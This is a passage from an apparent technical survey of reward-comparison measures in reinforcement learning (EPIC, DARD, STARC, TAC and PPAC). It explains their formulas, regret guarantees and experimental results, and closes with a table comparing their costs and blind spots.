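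EPIC can detect a difference between rewards that a policy test would miss. Gleave and colleagues built two gridworld rewards that have the same best policy when every move works as intended. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for one of them takes a longer route away from a cliff. A policy test without slips would find no difference, but the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

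Their regret bound, which contains the coverage factor $K$ described earlier, applies when each policy is the best one for its reward:

$$\text{Regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D.$$

$\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The bound is loose. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, every true reward is either −1 or 1, and $K$ has its lowest possible value of 1, then regret cannot exceed 200, but the bound is at least 1,600 times the distance. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below 0.125.

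### A mirage in the maze

In their main experiment, Gleave and colleagues fitted rewards for a maze in which a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They computed each reward's distance from the true one on data from a random policy, an expert and a mixture of the two. They then trained policies with nine seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
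|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

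EPIC clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones. The policies trained alongside the bad rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so testing those policies alone would have missed the problem. But with only two good rewards, the experiment provides little evidence about whether EPIC can rank rewards of similar quality.

Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to defeat the measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. On random data, Mirage therefore scored better than any of the learned rewards, although policies trained on it failed. The mixed data included the spot and revealed the error. Tien and colleagues got conflicting EPIC results on preference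 data and policy data for the same reason, because EPIC depends on what the data covers.

EPIC is quick to compute once the data exist. For a set of hand-written rewards on a simple task, the calculation took less than two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision. Its main limitation is that it needs the true reward. For use outside simulation, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the largest group of similar ones. This helps only if the rewards in that group don't share a mistake.

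### Leaving out impossible steps

To compute the canonical form, EPIC pairs states at random, including states that no single step connects. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contains no such steps, so the learned reward's values for them are close to arbitrary, and these values affect the EPIC distance.

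Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), changes the canonical form to

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where a model of the environment predicts $S'$ from $s$ and $S''$ from $s'$. The last term can still contain an impossible step, because it pairs two separately predicted states, but those states are usually close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

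DARD needs a transition model, which can be learned. EPIC includes impossible steps by design, since they might become possible in another environment, so DARD is better suited to robots whose physics will stay the same. Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in simulation, on navigation with several agents and on a robot arm. For learned rewards, it predicted policy performance significantly better than EPIC did.

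### STARC and worst-case regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to the way EPIC's bound measures regret. They argue that a loss matters in proportion to what was at stake, which is the difference between the best and worst returns any policy could get. They call a distance $d$ *sound* if some constant $U$ guarantees

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat R)$$

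whenever the learned reward ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$. EPIC's bound contains the size of the reward in place of this range, and a reward can be huge even if the agent's choices hardly affect the return.

For example, suppose a lamp near the drawer switches on and off at random. The true reward gives 100 when the lamp is on and 1 when the drawer is open. The learned reward also gives 100 for the lamp but subtracts 1 for an open drawer. The agent can't control the lamp, so a policy that maximises the learned reward keeps the drawer closed, which is the worst behaviour under the true reward. But if the lamp is on half the time in the data and the drawer is independently open half the time, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is only 0.01. EPIC's regret bound still holds, because the lamp makes the reward so large that the bound exceeds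 any possible regret.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that avoids this problem. One version uses the canonical form

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the next state after action $a$, and $V^{\pi}$ is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Averaging over the next state removes luck that the agent cannot influence, including the lamp. The next step divides each canonical reward by its size, and the last measures the distance between the results. In the example, the two canonical rewards are exact opposites, so they are as far apart as possible.

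Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound when there are finitely many states and actions. They also prove the converse, *completeness*, which means a large distance guarantees high regret for some choice of policies. EPIC also lacks completeness, because two rewards that rank all policies identically can have an EPIC distance above zero. The same is true of DARD in some environments, and Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for it.

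To compare the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. Measuring size and distance with sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Because the rewards were random numbers, the small gap between EPIC and DARD is weak evidence about learned rewards, where DARD's advantage comes from avoiding steps on which the reward is unreliable.

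STARC was harder to use with continuous states. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and several hand-written ones. The rewards ranked in the expected order, but a shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0. They attribute this to sampling noise, which always increases the estimate. They did not train policies on these rewards.

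### Agreement with ranked behaviour

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure that doesn't need the true reward. A person ranks several behaviours, the reward ranks the same ones by return, and the *trajectory alignment coefficient* (TAC) measures how well the rankings agree:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

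$P$ counts the pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ counts those they rank in opposite orders. $X$ counts the pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y$ counts those that only the person ties. Without ties, the measure is Kendall's τ.

Unlike the usual accuracy test, TAC can also compare uncertain outcomes. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a reward gives a car 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. It ranks these three trajectories correctly. But a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, so it ranks above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. With this policy included, the reward's ranking matches most people's preferences on five of the six pairs, and the coefficient falls to about 0.67.

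Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged only if the two behaviours in each pair start from the same distribution of states. Segments cut from the middle of episodes usually don't meet this condition.

In a small gridworld, the coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners then had to choose the better of two rewards for the same world. They chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so the study doesn't show how well the coefficient would work with a ranking that contains a person's mistakes.

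*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the coefficient on a harder problem, using a person's comparisons. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, and SAC trained policies on the resulting rewards. The average success rate was 63% for the six who saw the coefficient and 20% for the five who did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The second group's standard error was 20 points, which means that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four hardly ever did.

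The same paper turns the coefficient into a loss for fitting rewards. The penalty for a wrongly ordered pair has a fixed maximum, so a single bad label harms the fit less than it does with the usual preference loss. On the lander, Reacher and a hopping robot, the resulting rewards did as well as or better than those fitted with the usual loss.

Like preference accuracy, TAC evaluates a reward only on the behaviour someone ranked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. This requires some training, but the researcher can reuse the ranked trajectories for every new candidate reward.

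### PPAC and a ladder of policies

A pair of good and bad trajectories is an easy test. Wang and colleagues make it harder by constructing policies between the two and checking whether the reward ranks them all correctly. Their measure is the policy preference alignment coefficient (PPAC). It starts with pairs of trajectories that begin in the same state, and has five steps:

1. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate $Q^E(s,a)$, the true return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting like the expert.
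2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories. This is the bottom of the ladder.
3. Improve the policy repeatedly by making actions with a high $Q^E$ more likely.
4. Keep $K$ of these policies, spaced roughly evenly by estimated quality.
5. Run each policy from every starting state, add up the candidate reward and compare the resulting ranking with the ladder. PPAC is the average rank correlation.

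Each improvement in step 3 changes the policy to

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat A(s,a)/\alpha},$$

where $\hat A$ is the action's $Q^E$ minus the average $Q^E$ under the current policy. Suppose the first policy grips the drawer handle half of the time and otherwise drifts away, and $Q^E$ is 10 for gripping and 8 for drifting. With $\alpha = 2$, each round multiplies the odds of gripping by $e \approx 2.7$. The probability rises from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. Wang and colleagues prove that each policy is better than the last under the true reward, provided that $Q^E$ and the updates are exact.

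If a candidate reward swaps the top two of five policies and ranks the rest correctly, the Spearman correlation between its ranking and the correct one is 0.9. All candidates are scored on the same policies, so adding another candidate requires no further training.

The method assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from a single expert who is optimal under the true reward, and all the rejected ones from a single worse policy. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible because preferred trajectories usually represent desirable behaviour. The assumption suits a dataset that pairs expert demonstrations with mediocre attempts, but not the comparisons in PEBBLE, where early in training the preferred segment may only be the better of two bad ones, and the same segment can be preferred in one comparison and rejected in the next. The ladder would then lead towards a mediocre policy, and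 a reward that correctly favoured something better could get a poor score.

Wang and colleagues tested PPAC in a gridworld where the agent must use a key to open a door and reach a goal, and in HalfCheetah. They designed five rewards for each task. In the table, lower is better for STARC because it is a distance, and higher is better for the other two.

| Reward | STARC, gridworld | TAC, gridworld | PPAC, gridworld | STARC, HalfCheetah | TAC, HalfCheetah | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
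|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a wrong goal | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a wrong goal | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Constant (gridworld) or random (HalfCheetah) | 1.60 | −1.00 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

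Of the three, only PPAC ranked the rewards in the intended order on both tasks. STARC's distance for the shaped reward should have been zero, so its estimates were again too high. TAC gave a perfect score to every reward but the last, probably because every comparison was between an expert and a mediocre policy. Comparing more similar behaviours might have separated the rewards.

The score of −0.94 for a constant reward is odd, since the reward contains no information about the task. This is probably because good policies reach the goal sooner and so collect the constant fewer times. Wang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its PPAC score, but in a task like this one a large enough constant could reverse the ranking.

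The intended order came from how the researchers built the rewards. They did not report how well policies trained on the flawed rewards performed, so these results don't show how well PPAC predicts the outcome of training. They also note that a high score is meaningful only for behaviour the trajectories cover.

### Choosing between the measures

| Measure | Needs | Cost | Guarantee | Blind spots |
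|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | True reward and a set of transitions | Seconds to hours | Upper bound on regret, relative to the reward's size | Errors outside the data, and large rewards the agent cannot influence |
| DARD | The same, plus a transition model | The same, plus any cost of learning the model | No proven regret bound | The same as EPIC, and changes in the environment's physics |
| STARC | True reward and the ability to sample next states | Estimating the value of one fixed policy under each reward | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret in finite environments | Noisy estimates in continuous tasks |
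| TAC | Ranked behaviour | A person's time, with almost no computing | No regret bound | Behaviour nobody ranked, and differences that easy pairs do not reveal |
| PPAC | Expert and worse trajectories, and a simulator | One ladder for all candidates, plus test episodes | Correct order of the ladder if $Q^E$ and the updates are exact | Behaviour not on the ladder, and an expert who is not optimal |

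In a simulated benchmark, where the true reward is available, EPIC is a first check that needs little compute if the data mix expert and random behaviour. DARD is preferable if a good transition model exists. With a real robot and only human comparisons, TAC is the practical choice, and PPAC is an option if the data include real expertise and a simulator is available.

There is little evidence on how well any of the five measures predicts success in manipulation. Wulfe and colleagues came closest to testing this, with a simulated arm, while the main tests of the other measures used mazes, gridworlds, random environments, a lunar lander and a running robot. The check that Luo and colleagues run before training predicted results on two manipulation tasks, but it tests for only one kind of mistake.
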